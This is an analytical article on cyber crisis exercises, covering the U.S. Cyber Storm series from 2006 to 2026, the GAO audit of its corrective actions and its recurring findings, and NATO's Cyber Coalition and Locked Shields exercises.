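# Cyber crisis exercises: Cyber Storm, CISA tabletop packages and NATO exercises

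## What a cyber exercise is, and the first two Cyber Storms, 2006 to 2008

A cyber crisis exercise is a rehearsal of the response to a serious cyberattack. Organizers write a story in which attackers break into computer systems, and the technicians, managers, lawyers, press officers and government officials who would deal with such an attack work through it. Exercises range from two-hour sessions at one company to events with thousands of players. The main U.S. series is Cyber Storm, which the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) began in 2006 and its Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) now runs. CISA also offers free packages that organizations can use to run their own exercises. NATO's large exercises are Cyber Coalition and Locked Shields.

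Only some of these exercises are tabletop exercises, in which people sit in a room and say what they would do. Cyber Storm is a functional exercise, where the attack is fictional but players carry out their real procedures, with actual calls, reports and decisions. In Locked Shields, a live-fire exercise, players defend running computers on a closed network against live attackers.

### What each form can and cannot test

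Tabletop exercises are the cheapest of the three. A facilitator describes an emergency and asks what each person would do, and the group talks it through. *Guide to Test, Training, and Exercise Programs for IT Plans and Capabilities* (Grance, Nolan and colleagues, 2006) points out that nobody deploys any equipment. An hour can be enough to reveal that two departments each expect the other to call the police, or that the plan names a manager who left last year. But a tabletop can't show what happens when someone makes the call, because a participant can say "I would alert the federal government" without having to find the number or wait behind other callers.

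In a functional exercise, players respond as they would at work, down to looking up phone numbers. Exercise control, the staff who run the scenario, sends them injects, which are planned pieces of information such as an alert or a news story. This exposes outdated contact lists, slow approvals and overloaded inboxes. But the attack exists only in messages, so if a player reports that her team has cut an infected server off the network, there is no real server on which to check the claim. DHS's *Cyber Storm II Final Report* (2009) acknowledges that the organizers did not design the scenario to test the technical security of systems.

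Live-fire exercises cover that gap, because the red team (the attackers) actually gets in if the blue team (the defenders) fails to stop it. But they use the exercise's own closed network, so a good result is evidence of the defenders' skill and much weaker evidence about the network they normally defend.

Official vocabulary differs a little from this. The Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) sorts exercises into seven types in its *Homeland Security Exercise and Evaluation Program* (2020), the US doctrine for exercises of every kind. Four are based on discussion (seminars, workshops, tabletops and games) and three on action (drills, functional exercises and full-scale exercises). Seminars take the least planning and training time and full-scale exercises the most, according to FEMA's *Continuum of Exercises*. Live-fire is not on the list, perhaps because the doctrine also has to cover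 emergencies such as chemical spills. DHS called the first Cyber Storm "full-scale", but "functional" is the better label because FEMA now uses "full-scale" for exercises that move people and equipment in real time, which was never the purpose of Cyber Storm.

FEMA's planners follow the same cycle for every form of exercise. They begin with objectives, which should be specific enough that an observer can tell whether players met them. FEMA's example is a city whose staff must send out a public alert about a chemical spill within 15 minutes of hearing of it. The planners then write a scenario, choosing events that will force players to attempt those tasks. For functional exercises, they break the scenario into a timed list of injects and note how they expect players to respond to each one. During play, evaluators compare what people do with what the plans call for. Afterward, they write an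 after-action report on what went well, what went badly and why, and the participants agree on an improvement plan that gives each correction an owner and a deadline.

The last step is the easiest for organizations to skip. FEMA wants them to track each correction until it is finished and then check that it worked, if necessary in another exercise. The first two Cyber Storms are a good case for studying this step because federal auditors followed the corrections from one exercise to the next.

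### Cyber Storm I, February 2006

DHS held Cyber Storm I from 6 to 10 February 2006, on instructions from Congress. It was the first DHS-sponsored cyber exercise to include private companies along with state, federal and foreign governments, according to CISA's *Cyber Storm I*. It cost about $3.7 million, according to *Critical Infrastructure Protection* (2008), an audit by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which examines federal programs for Congress.

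The players came from eight federal departments and three agencies, the states of Michigan, Montana and New York, and the governments of Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. Eleven information technology companies, seven electric companies, two airlines and one financial company also played. DHS's *Cyber Storm Exercise Report* (2006) counts more than 100 participating organizations from over 60 locations. DHS's *Fact Sheet* (2006) gives a figure of more than 110, which covers planning as well as play.

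The scenario writers invented a loose coalition of well-financed "hacktivists", people who hack for political ends, with a grievance against globalization. The coalition attacked energy, transportation and information technology companies, and to a lesser degree telecommunications. It also attacked governments, to slow their response and make the public lose faith in them, and planted false stories in the news media. None of this touched real systems. DHS ran most of the exercise on a separate network. Exercise control worked from Secret Service headquarters in Washington and sent more than 700 injects by e-mail and telephone, and players added thousands of messages of their own. Spam filters probably blocked some injects, since DHS's later list of corrections includes a better e-mail connection to prevent this.

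DHS printed one strand of the scenario as a sample. In it, a state's chief information security officer learns that hackers have broken into a database of medical records. Federal warnings mention unspecified cyber threats. The officer asks the Multi-State Information Sharing and Analysis Center, through which states exchange threat information, and learns that six other states have similar problems. Then state systems, from welfare to licensing, start to fail, apparently because of a virus. The officer briefs the governor, who decides that the events are connected and opens the state's emergency operations center. The state stops the attacks, and the attackers threaten to attack again unless it pays them.

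That state put the pieces together. At the national level players mostly did not, and the reasons are worth following in order.

Responders generally coped with single attacks, and to some extent with several at once, as long as they could treat each one as a separate event. Most did so, with an electric company and an airline, for example, each dealing with its own problem. The job of noticing that one group was behind all the attacks fell mainly to the U.S. Computer Emergency Readiness Team (US-CERT), the DHS team that analyzed cyber threats and sent out warnings.

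By then, US-CERT was overwhelmed by e-mailed reports and questions from companies and agencies. It had no agreed scheme for deciding which reports mattered most, and the team found that it could not track the overall situation and do technical analysis at the same time.

US-CERT's superiors made this worse. The National Cyber Response Coordination Group, a committee of senior officials from the agencies with a role in cybersecurity, was supposed to advise the government on strategy. It had too few technical experts to interpret incoming information, so it borrowed experts from US-CERT. DHS judged that US-CERT served the group well but that its work as a clearinghouse suffered as a result.

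Players further out felt the effects when they received several alerts about the same issue and could not tell which was current. Most reported difficulty finding accurate, up-to-date sources of information. Those who had not dealt with another organization before often did not know which one to contact or whom to ask for, and they found it hard to build trust with strangers during a crisis.

Many players wanted a single point of contact for information and thought it should be US-CERT, although US-CERT received more mail that week than it could read. A single contact helps only if its staff can sort what arrives, so the request for one belongs with the request for a way to rank incidents. A tabletop exercise probably would not have revealed this, because "we would inform US-CERT" sounds sensible in a discussion no matter how many people say it.

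DHS drew eight lessons from the week. The table lists them in GAO's later wording, and the last column gives the number of corrective activities DHS had completed for each lesson by June 2008.

| Lesson | What players lacked in 2006 | Activities finished |
|---|---|---|
| Interagency coordination groups | Technical experts in the coordination group, and a link from it to private companies | 24 of 32 |
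| Contingency planning, risk assessment, roles and responsibilities | Known contacts, and backup means of communication | 8 of 15 |
| Integration of incidents across infrastructures | A way to rank reports and combine them | 9 of 16 |
| Access to information | One current source | 8 of 15 |
| Coordination of response activities | A clear division of work when attacks coincide | 11 of 15 |
| Strategic communications and public relations | Matching press plans in government and business | 1 of 5 |
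| Processes, tools and technology | A procedure for turning classified information into something they could share | 8 of 12 |
| The exercise program | Regular, smaller exercises | 9 of 11 |

The lesson on public relations came from the false news stories. DHS thought that a public panicked by wrong coverage could have done more damage than the attackers.

Officials did not treat the flaws as an embarrassment. *Simulated IT Attacks Reveal Response Flaws* (Hines, 2006) reported that Andy Purdy, then acting director of DHS's National Cyber Security Division, told reporters that perfect results would have meant a badly designed test. He had a point, because participants learn little from an exercise they don't struggle with. But this defense will be less convincing if the same flaws turn up in the next exercise, because people will want to know why they weren't corrected.

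### Cyber Storm II, March 2008

Cyber Storm II ran from 10 to 14 March 2008 and cost about $6.4 million. Planning took 18 months. Eighteen federal agencies, nine states and more than 40 companies took part, along with the same four foreign governments. Over 100 people now staffed exercise control. They kept in touch with observers at the players' offices and played the roles of organizations that were not taking part.

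This time the fictional attackers targeted communications. They forged digital certificates, which browsers use to recognize genuine websites, and used them to lure people to fake sites. They also attacked the servers that translate web addresses and the routers that carry telephone traffic. Addresses ending in ".com", ".net" and ".gov" became unreliable, as did telephone service, including calls to 911. Chemical companies, railroads and pipelines faced separate problems.

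DHS saw a good deal of progress. Written procedures had improved "dramatically" since 2006. The response teams of the five countries now shared information through an online tool, which they had set up because of problems in Cyber Storm I and which gave them a much better shared view of events. The tool is the clearest example from these two exercises of a fix that worked when players relied on it.

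Organizations followed their procedures for raising alert levels, but each used its own scale. US-CERT might be at severity level 4 while the national threat level was orange, the information technology industry's center was at "AlertCon 2" and the Defense Department was at "INFOCON 3". Outsiders could not tell what a change meant or what it required of them. One company found a solution to a widespread attack but hesitated to share it because it was unsure whether the law allowed this. It had not looked into the question beforehand. It eventually passed the solution on by word of mouth, but DHS thought the uncertainty might have delayed everyone else's repair.

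GAO staff attended the exercise and afterwards interviewed participants from the Departments of Transportation, Justice and Energy, from three information sharing and analysis centers (for the states, the information technology industry and the electricity industry), and from the chemical sector. The group was small, and GAO warned against generalizing from it, but its members were well placed and their comments were more critical than DHS's own account.

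Participants found the exercise worth their time. One official called the exercises invaluable because the agency could update its call lists and practice its response. Participants also understood who did what much better than in 2006. But some players said they had not known that US-CERT had raised its alert level, and one had not known how to reach US-CERT. Another said US-CERT had sent out information without resolving contradictions in it, even after the player's industry center contacted US-CERT. Companies passed information to DHS that never seemed to reach anyone who made decisions. Most of the scenarios involved crimes, but law enforcement officers suspected that other players were not reporting the crimes to them, so they could not properly rehearse an investigation.

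The exercise itself caused some of the problems. Players had trouble receiving e-mail and opening the exercise's web page. Several said that an encrypted communications system had failed, but DHS replied that it had turned the system off because of security concerns. One official said that "doomsday" scenarios gave agencies little chance to practice for ordinary incidents. Participants agreed that smaller and more frequent exercises would help, as several players had recommended in 2006.

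### The audit of September 2008

After Cyber Storm I, DHS drew up 66 activities to address the exercise's eight lessons. (The table above adds up to 121 because many activities addressed more than one lesson.) To check on these activities, GAO auditors read the new operating procedures, looked for evidence of new staff and of completed tabletop exercises, and visited US-CERT to see changes to its network and technology.

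As of June 2008, they could confirm that 42 of the 66 activities were complete. DHS reported one more as complete but could not produce sufficient evidence. That activity was apparently a segment on intelligence and law enforcement to prepare for Cyber Storm II. Another 16 activities were ongoing, with no completion dates, and 7 were planned, with completion dates.

DHS had finished nearly two thirds of the activities on its list, but many of the problems that participants described in 2008 resembled those of 2006. GAO matched the complaints about roles and responsibilities to four of the eight original lessons, and heard the same calls for better communication and a better exercise program. It attributed the recurring problems to the unfinished activities, and warned that until DHS scheduled and completed them, DHS risked spending money on exercises that repeated old lessons.

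That is probably only half of the explanation, because many of the 66 activities were purchases, meetings or inquiries, and one was to hold Cyber Storm II. DHS bought 15 satellite phones. It "researched" secure cell phones, and the research itself counted as a completed activity. It created four new positions at US-CERT, which also counted as complete, but filling the team's vacancies with qualified people was still only a plan. A confirmed activity was one that DHS had demonstrably carried out, and the audit did not measure whether anyone responded better as a result.

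The most telling of the confirmed activities was to make sure that every organization dealing with the coordination group understood when it would go into action, at what level, and with what implications. Yet officials from the information sharing centers told GAO after Cyber Storm II that companies did not understand what the group was responsible for or what its activation meant for them. DHS may have finished this activity between the exercise in March and the auditors' cutoff in June, in which case the complaint would not show that the activity failed. If DHS finished it earlier, companies received an explanation but did not understand it.

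Public relations showed the opposite pattern. DHS had completed only one of five activities, the worst score of any lesson, but participants generally agreed that dealings with the media had gone well in 2008, though government and business still hardly coordinated their messages. DHS had put a public relations specialist into the coordination group and a technical specialist into its own press office. These two placements may have helped more than completing a long list of activities would have. The number of completed activities, whether high or low, was a poor guide to how well players did.

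Better doctrine has not removed this difficulty. In the *Homeland Security Exercise and Evaluation Program*, FEMA's example of a good corrective action is a seminar to clear up confusion among organizations that respond to chemical spills. The deadlines are for planning the seminar and listing whom to invite. A city could meet both and the organizations could still be as confused as before. The city would have to test them on another spill to see whether the seminar had helped, which is why FEMA also asks for a check on corrections after they are completed.

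GAO recommended only that DHS schedule and complete the corrections before the next Cyber Storm, due in 2010. In a letter of 22 August 2008, DHS agreed and said it had since finished over 70 percent of them, but it objected that many of the remaining activities were long-term, depended on outsiders, or were continuous work with no end date. GAO did not update its figures, because DHS had not sent enough evidence, and did not accept most of the objection. Issuing guidance on public statements to the industry centers, for example, could be finished by a given date. Where work did depend on others, DHS could still set milestones, and its own exercise guidance required a time frame for every correction.

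In its final report on Cyber Storm II the following July, DHS went further and called the return of similar findings "desirable and to be expected". It reasoned that the exercises were growing, new players joined each time, and one finding could have many causes. This is partly right, because Cyber Storm II had three times as many states as its predecessor, brought in the chemical industry and disabled the players' telephones. A player's confusion in 2008 therefore did not necessarily mean they had failed to learn in 2006. But if DHS welcomes both repeated and new findings, no result could count against the program. DHS could have avoided this problem by measuring something in both exercises, such as the time between the first report of an attack and the moment the affected companies knew whom to call. Neither of its two reports gives such a figure.

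## Cyber Storm from 2010 to 2026: what changed and which findings came back

Players in 2006 and 2008 had complained that they did not know who was responsible for what. By Cyber Storm III, in September 2010, the government had a new plan to address this, the National Cyber Incident Response Plan, which describes how federal agencies coordinate during a significant cyber incident. The exercise was the main test of the plan, according to *Cyber Storm*, CISA's overview of the series. DHS meant to refine the plan afterward. Eleven states took part, up from nine in 2008, along with 12 foreign governments, up from four, and 60 companies, up from 40.

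DHS then tried the smaller exercises that players had twice asked for, splitting Cyber Storm IV into 15, some of them tabletops. Seven states each had their own, nine others practiced working together through their information sharing center, and 11 countries held an international one. Small exercises let a state test its own plan thoroughly, but they can't reproduce the volume of messages that overwhelmed US-CERT in 2006. In March 2016 DHS returned to one large event for Cyber Storm V, with more than 1,200 players and the first dedicated participation by health care and retail. It planned Cyber Storm VI for spring 2018, with a focus on manufacturing and transportation.

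The next exercise was held remotely over three days in August 2020, with about 2,000 participants (CISA, 2020). CISA's *Cyber Storm 2020 After-Action Report* (2021) describes a scenario in which two hostile states and their criminal associates exploited weaknesses in three basic parts of the internet: the system that translates web addresses, the companies that issue digital certificates, and the method networks use to route traffic to one another. Each organization picked from eight versions of the attack. Forged certificates and attacks on address servers had also featured in 2008, so the 2020 exercise was a chance to see whether players now handled them better. CISA later credited it with raising awareness of these weaknesses, which is less than showing that players had improved.

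On 1 January 2021 Congress enacted a defense act whose Section 1744 calls for a National Cyber Exercise. Cyber Storm VIII was the first in the series to carry that title. Congress had ordered the original exercises too, so the act gave an existing program a stronger legal basis, and the format stayed the same.

### Cyber Storm VIII, March 2022

More than 2,000 people took part in Cyber Storm VIII from 7 to 10 March 2022, from over 100 companies, 33 federal departments and agencies, nine states and 15 other countries. In the scenario in CISA's *Cyber Storm VIII* (2022), an attacker called Network Controller had a tool for exploiting a previously unknown software flaw. The attacker broke into remote workers' home networks and followed their connections into company networks, where the players faced stolen data, ransomware or both.

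Factories and utilities often keep their industrial systems off the internet, so the planners had the attacker's malicious code arrive on an engineer's laptop or a memory stick and run at a set time. In the scenario, robots malfunctioned, plants closed, water quality suffered, and trains and buses stopped running normally. Angry customers posted about it on a simulated social media site.

CISA drew five findings from the week. The most awkward was that national plans had little influence on how companies responded. The National Cyber Incident Response Plan then in force dated from 2016, before CISA existed, and participants thought it did not fully explain how CISA and the FBI divide their work. Companies also pointed out that there are many national policy documents and that during an attack they have little immediate use for one that doesn't deal with the attack itself. States used the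 plan more, often as a model for their own, but could not tell from it what federal help they would get.

The other findings were that organizations still had trouble sharing information, they needed to train staff on their own incident response plans, office and industrial teams had to coordinate, and talking to the public early helped. Many companies managed the attacks on their office and industrial systems as separate incidents because their procedures treated them separately. In 2006 an electric company and an airline had each dealt with its own attack in isolation, and now the same thing was happening between teams within a single company.

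The federal response advanced in two ways. First, the scenario became serious enough that agencies convened a Cyber Unified Coordination Group, a temporary team for managing one major incident. CISA says this was the first time in the series that such a group had formed "organically", in response to events in the scenario. The group held several conference calls a day. Second, CISA, the FBI and the National Security Agency (NSA) wrote a joint advisory with their counterparts in Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, and released it during the exercise. No earlier Cyber Storm had produced a joint advisory.

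CISA took the advisory as proof that the process for writing joint warnings had matured since 2020. Seven agencies in five countries agreed on a usable text within days, which is a good result. But CISA didn't say how long drafting took in either year, and it also said the advisory reflected real collaboration already under way. The agencies may therefore have learned to work this way outside the exercise. A month later CISA, the FBI, the NSA and the Department of Energy issued a real advisory about attackers who could take over industrial control devices. It's hard to say how much the rehearsal contributed to it.

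Players outside government knew less about the attacks than those inside it. They were often unaware of the scope and details as the attacks spread, and partly made up for this by reading the simulated social media.

### Cyber Storm IX, April 2024

More than 2,200 people from over 200 organizations took part in the next exercise over three days. It centered on food and agriculture, which earlier exercises had neglected, and included 30 private organizations from that sector. The fictional attackers, the NS9 Snakes, got in through cloud services that customers had misconfigured. The attack slowed the movement of food from factories to shops and left grocery stores unable to process payments, according to HSToday's *CISA’s Cyber Storm X Marks Two Decades of National Cybersecurity Preparedness Exercises*, a reprint of a CISA announcement.

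CISA's *Cyber Storm IX* (2024) has eight findings:

1. Cloud security depends on both customers and providers, and they have different ideas about who is responsible for what.
2. Response plans are maturing, but organizations still find points where everything depends on one person, and still struggle to connect technicians with lawyers, press officers and managers.
3. Victims might report attacks sooner if the federal government shared information faster and more widely.
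4. Organizations want a simpler way to report attacks to the government.
5. Participants do not understand well how federal agencies coordinate during a significant incident.
6. Governments need better processes for sharing information with one another.
7. Organizations value their information sharing centers, and the state and local "fusion centers" that link police forces with federal agencies, but want more from both.
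8. Responders coordinate better with people they already know.

Staff from cloud providers were on the exercise's simulation team, ready to help customers investigate. Far fewer players contacted them than CISA had expected. CISA concluded that victims are slow to turn to their provider, but it also gave other possible reasons. Some players had still not discovered that the attack involved the cloud when the exercise ended. Others had invested in their own response teams and may not have needed help. Many buy cloud services through a reseller and would call it first. CISA did not say how many players were in each position, although a company with a capable team is much better prepared than one that hasn't noticed the attack.

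The evidence about contracts is stronger. Most participants had not read their service agreements closely before the exercise, so they did not know how much help the provider owed them or how soon. Several learned during the exercise what documents they would need to regain access to a locked account.

Players who reported an attack to the government received no follow-up, and some said they would be more likely to report if communication went both ways. They also found it confusing to work out where to report. A state under attack might have to report to the Treasury about its tax department, to the Department of Health and Human Services about its health agency, and to two more departments about its transportation systems.

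Federal officials disagreed about how bad the incident was. CISA and its partner agencies rated it "High (Orange)" on the national scoring system, but the Cyber Response Group, which meets under the National Security Council, thought an incident of that size should realistically be "Severe (Red)". The shared scale is still an improvement on 2008, when each organization used its own alert scale. Some important agencies did not take part in the scoring because they could not spare the staff. CISA called this a significant concern, since they might also be busy with something else in a real emergency.

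The group recommended setting up a Cyber Unified Coordination Group, but time ran out before players could see what it would do. Agencies had convened one during an exercise two years earlier and run it for days, yet companies were still asking what such a group was for.

### Which problems came back

Four problems from 2006 recur in both of the later reports.

| Problem | 2006 | 2022 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
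| Knowing whom to contact | Players did not know whom to ask for at unfamiliar organizations | The council of information sharing centers had no defined threshold for calling CISA | Many had trouble finding outside contacts, and some did not know whom to tell in their own organization |
| Backup communications | Players lacked a second means of communication | Federal teams used internal chat and considered a dedicated group for real incidents | Some lost their main channel and had no second one on record |
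| Classified information | Agencies lacked a procedure for making it shareable | Agencies released unclassified summaries, but declassification was still slow | Companies and states had staff with clearances who still did not receive it |
| Unclear roles | Players lacked a clear division of work when attacks coincided | The national plan did not fully divide the work of CISA and the FBI | Companies did not know what agencies would do with their reports |

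A complaint can recur in the table even if fewer people have reason to make it. The row on classified information shows some progress, from no procedure to one that works slowly. The remaining problem also occurs outside exercises. CISA cites a 2023 GAO review in which 13 of 21 organizations said that limits on sharing classified or sensitive information hampered them. Players in 2024 added that officials spent too long deciding how to label information that was often already public or had come from companies.

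In 2006 players wanted a single point of contact, which they thought should be US-CERT, and in 2024 they still wanted one place to report attacks, preferably CISA. Foreign governments had a similar difficulty because several CISA offices deal with them and it was unclear which one was in charge.

Other lessons from 2006 led to improvement. Public relations was a weakness then, but in 2022 organizations that spoke to customers early influenced the coverage, and none of the 2024 findings is specifically about public relations. DHS had also promised regular smaller exercises, and in 2024 CISA held three seminars and three tabletops to prepare participants for the main event.

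### Why they came back

GAO blamed the repeated findings of 2008 on unfinished corrections. Unfinished corrections also explain some of the findings that have come back since, and the national plan is the best example. Participants in 2022 said it was out of date, and the defense act for fiscal year 2022 required CISA to update it every two years. In September 2024, five months after Cyber Storm IX, a revised draft had still not been released for public comment. The agencies therefore still had the old plan when players in 2024 were confused about federal coordination.

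It has also become harder to check whether anyone carries out the recommendations. GAO could audit DHS's 66 activities one by one. CISA's 2024 table of findings and recommendations has no column for deadlines, and many of its entries are addressed to groups as broad as "cloud customers" or "the federal government". CISA can't order a grocery chain to set up a backup channel, but it could set dates for the items addressed to itself, such as choosing one office to deal with foreign governments.

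DHS's explanation in 2009 was that new players joined each time, and they have kept joining since. Water utilities were new in 2022, and many food companies took part in 2024. The aims for Cyber Storm IX in a CISA planning document (2022) include bringing in partners from critical infrastructure while letting past participants return.

Newcomers don't explain every recurring finding. Several of the most persistent complaints, including slow declassification and missing replies to reports, concern the federal government, which has played every time. Staff turnover inside agencies may have contributed, but an agency should be able to keep a procedure when people leave. A record number of veteran organizations played in 2022, but CISA analyzed trends across all participants together and didn't compare veterans with first-timers. Better results among veterans would have been evidence that taking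 part helps, although organizations that keep coming back may simply be better prepared.

Planners may also design scenarios to overwhelm people, so that something always breaks. This reasonably explains some findings. Three days was too short to see a coordination group at work in 2024, and in 2022 the leaders of the information sharing centers ran out of time to work with federal officials as they normally would. But a demanding scenario doesn't explain an unread contract or a missing backup channel well, because both problems existed before the exercise began.

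CISA also has no fixed measure that it applies from one exercise to the next. This doesn't cause problems to recur, but it prevents anyone from telling whether they are shrinking. The cloud providers received "considerably fewer inquiries than anticipated", but the report gives neither the actual nor the expected number, so later planners can't use it to tell whether players have improved. In FedScoop's *Can government and industry prove they’re ready for a cyberattack?* (2026), Kathy Hsu proposed that partners in joint exercises agree beforehand on what counts as success, record how long each decision takes, and repeat the relevant test after fixing a weakness. Her commentary does not discuss Cyber Storm, but the method would supply the kind of timings that the reports on the first two exercises also lacked.

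### CISA's evidence of progress, and Cyber Storm X

CISA is more confident that the exercises bring improvement. Security Magazine carried its statement after the 2020 exercise that "each Cyber Storm our coordination and capabilities get better", which ExecutiveGov attributed to Brian Harrell, an assistant director. The best support for this claim is the joint advisory of 2022, which concerns cooperation among governments. For companies, the evidence is mostly testimony. In the announcement that HSToday reprinted, under the heading "The Results Speak for Themselves", one past participant expected the new relationships to be useful in future, an infrastructure operator said the exercise had strengthened its preparedness, and a state official said it had improved the agency's position tenfold. These people evidently found the exercise worthwhile, but CISA chose the quotations, and no measurement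 supports "tenfold".

Attendance grew from about 500 in 2006, by CISA's count, to roughly 2,000 in 2020, and has stayed near that level since. The growth shows that organizations want to take part, though they might do so for the contacts alone.

Jason Wells, a section chief at CISA, wrote the announcement of Cyber Storm X, which Targeted News Service listed on 13 August 2026. Wells expected 2,000 owners and operators of critical infrastructure to take part that fall. He mentioned geopolitical activity, compromised devices at the edge of networks, and AI among the current threats, but gave neither a scenario nor exact dates. As of early December 2026, there was no readily available public confirmation that CISA had held the exercise or called it off. CISA published its last two after-action reports about five months after the exercises, so findings from a fall exercise would probably not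 appear before spring 2027.

It is also unclear whether staff cuts at CISA have reached the people who run exercises or affected the program. *CISA promises proactive defense in new strategic plan* (Geller, 2026) reported that the agency was "still recovering from major workforce cuts" in October 2026. The gap of about two and a half years since Cyber Storm IX is longer than the usual two, but the planned date of Cyber Storm VI and the actual date of its successor were also more than two years apart. Cyber Storm depends heavily on staff time, both in exercise control and at the agencies that play. Even in 2024, a staff shortage limited the scoring of the incident and the FBI's part in the exercise.

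## NATO's Cyber Coalition and Locked Shields, 2008 to 2026

Cyber Storm participants practice coordination but don't defend working computers. NATO countries practice both skills in separate annual exercises. In Cyber Coalition, which began in 2008, national teams work through a shared scenario and decide what to tell one another. Allied Command Transformation, the NATO command that develops the alliance's future methods and equipment, leads the exercise. In Locked Shields, which began in 2010, teams defend working computers in a scored live-fire contest. The Cooperative Cyber Defence Centre of Excellence (CCDCOE), a NATO-accredited research and training center in Tallinn, Estonia, runs it.

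A country could do well in Locked Shields, which is a contest, and badly in Cyber Coalition, where the main task is to share information with other countries. Its technicians might remove an intruder from their network in an afternoon but never tell the neighboring country that the same intruder attacks next.

### Cyber Coalition: deciding what to share

Exercise control works from CR14, Estonia's national cyber range, a closed network built for practice. Most players take part from their own countries. About 200 of the 1,300 participants in 2025 were in Tallinn, according to Fiorenza's *NATO practises collective cyber defence during Cyber Coalition 2025*. The others worked remotely with foreign colleagues, as they would in a real attack. A few teams travel, including one that Canada sent to France to work beside the French military's cyber defense center, according to the Government of Canada's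 *CAFCYBERCOM strengthens Allied cyber resilience during NATO’s Exercise CYBER COALITION 25* (2025).

Teams from 29 NATO members and seven partner countries worked through seven storylines in Cyber Coalition 2025. Allied Command Transformation's *NATO Cyber Coalition 2025* (2025) mentions attacks on critical infrastructure, weaknesses in space systems, disrupted operations and malicious activity inside backup systems. The Record reported that the planners kept all seven below the threshold of Article 5, the clause in NATO's treaty under which members treat an armed attack on one as an attack on all. Below that threshold, each government remains in charge of its own response and its allies choose how much to help, which makes sharing information much more important.

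The backup storyline makes a good worked example, though the details here are illustrative because NATO has described only the theme. The steps come from *НАТО провела крупнейшие в своей истории киберучения* (Николаев, 2026), a report by the Russian state outlet Vesti. According to the report, NATO's press service listed four tasks for players in 2026: detect malicious activity, judge its effect on operations, coordinate a response and restore what the attack had damaged.

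Suppose a technician at a military fuel depot notices that the backup server contacts an unknown address every night. An intruder who has altered the backups can return each time the depot uses them to restore its systems after an attack. Because the depot's ordering system still works, a purely technical team might treat the problem as minor. But if another country's troops get their fuel from the depot, their commander needs to know that the system may not be recoverable.

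Other countries may use the same backup software, and an early warning would give them time to check it. But the team isn't certain yet, and a false alarm would make a dozen countries search for a problem that doesn't exist. The warning would also reveal a weakness in the depot, and the best evidence may come from a classified source. The team could send only the technical traces, such as the suspicious address, and leave out the victim's name. That would protect the depot, but the recipients couldn't tell how serious the matter is.

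Finally, the team may need help to clean the system. Players in 2025 tried out the Virtual Cyber Incident Support Capability, through which NATO commands and member countries respond together quickly to an intrusion. Before foreign specialists can help, someone has to let them see the victim's data, and players may find that nobody on duty has the authority to do so. Most of these difficulties concern permission and trust, which a contest between technical teams would hardly test.

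### The 2026 edition

Cyber Coalition 2026 ran from 27 November to 4 December. Teams responded to attacks on digital systems in their own countries, whereas they had previously defended fictional ones, according to InternetUA's *НАТО провело в Естонії найбільші кібернавчання в історії Альянсу* (2026), a summary of a Financial Times report. The attackers targeted digital copies of power, transport and communications networks, not the real systems, according to Amoussou (2026), in *Guerre hybride*.

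Setting an exercise in the players' own countries rather than an invented one should make its lessons more useful. Players have to know which minister can close a railway and which substation supplies the airport, whereas in an invented country they have to accept whatever laws, contacts and power lines the planners have written, and can blame any confusion on the script. But a realistic exercise also reveals real weaknesses, which governments may hesitate to show to 30 or more other countries.

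In the main scenario, an unnamed adversary made coordinated attacks on countries in Eastern Europe and the Balkans to disable energy supplies and disrupt aviation and railways. National teams also dealt with ransomware, stolen data and failing satellite communications. In one scenario, malware had compromised a system that defends against drones. NATO's communications agency, the NCIA, wrote the malware for the exercise, so at least part of the event involved more than messages about imaginary attacks. Planners drew on Russia's war against Ukraine to add disinformation and attempts to manipulate public opinion, and Ukrainian specialists took part. NATO did not name Russia as the attacker, but InternetUA noted that the adversary copied the methods of Russian intelligence services.

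Zazoom's *Dentro l'esercitazione Nato contro una campagna ibrida in Europa* (2026), an excerpt from the Italian newspaper Linkiesta, describes how such a crisis may start with a power cut, continue with sabotaged communications and false news, and end with a country unable to support its own military operations. As in the first Cyber Storm, each event could look like a different organization's responsibility, but here the events are also connected across borders.

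A one-week exercise may be too short to practice catching attackers while they prepare. Jean-Charles Ellermann-Kingombe, a NATO assistant secretary general, said the attackers who hit Polish energy and heating plants in December 2025 had begun preparing about nine months earlier. Defenders have their best chance to prevent damage during those months. Players in an exercise know that something is about to happen, so they get little practice at noticing an unexpected intruder.

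Reports differ on how many people took part. InternetUA gives the Financial Times figure of over 1,800, and Amoussou gives more than 2,000. Николаев reports that NATO's press service gave about 1,300 from 29 member countries and mentioned representatives of partner countries separately. The lower figure may leave out the partners, which would explain some of the gap. NATO gave the same figure for 2025 and, according to Mind's *Ukraine took part in a large-scale NATO cyber defense exercise*, for 2023. By any of these figures, the exercise has grown since 2022, when around 1,000 people attended, according to Estonian World's *Tallinn hosts NATO’s cyber training exercise*.

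It is much harder to find out what the players learned. The exercise director, Commander Tony Santos, said the aim in 2026 was to test existing procedures and identify gaps. NATO's public account of the previous edition praises collaboration, innovation and trust, but mentions no gaps, failed procedures or promised corrections. CISA, by comparison, published eight findings from Cyber Storm IX, several of them embarrassing to the federal government.

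NATO has a reasonable motive for saying less, since a list of the gaps between its members' defenses would be useful to Russia. But secrecy also protects organizers who don't fix problems. NATO may keep an internal list of corrections like the one GAO audited after Cyber Storm I. Its members could check such a list, but the public can't verify the improvement.

### Locked Shields: two days under attack

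Locked Shields has grown from 60 people from four nations in 2010 to more than 4,000 people from 41 nations (Kovacs, 2026, *Locked Shields 2026*). Attendance was the same in 2025 and 2026. The organizers work in Tallinn, and the teams connect from their own countries.

In the exercise's scenario, a fictional ally called Berylia is under sustained attack and asks for help. Each blue team plays a multinational Rapid Reaction Team that arrives to defend Berylia's systems. These include power grids, 5G telephone networks, satellite systems and the battle management systems that commanders use to follow and direct their forces, according to CCDCOE's *World’s largest cyber defence exercise Locked Shields kicks off in Tallinn* (2026). Teams also defended air defense systems and, for the first time, an election system.

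The blue team did not build the systems it defends, so it first has to learn how they work. The team of Romania, Ukraine and Moldova had a training and familiarization phase from 13 to 21 April and came under attack on 22 and 23 April, according to the EU-run Digital Skills and Jobs Platform's *Locked Shields 2026* (2026). The red team launched about 8,000 attacks over those two days, according to CCDCOE. If that figure covers all 16 blue teams together, each faced about 500, or one every few minutes. No team can investigate every attack thoroughly, so its leaders have to decide which systems matter most, and also who can take a meal break.

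CCDCOE's announcements don't include the scoring formula, but in this kind of contest a team gains points for keeping services running and for doing good work on its reports and other tasks, and loses points when attacks succeed or services fail. A team therefore can't win by switching everything off, which would keep attackers out of the power grid but also leave Berylia without electricity. Even a smaller precaution, such as blocking a suspicious group of addresses, may cut off legitimate users.

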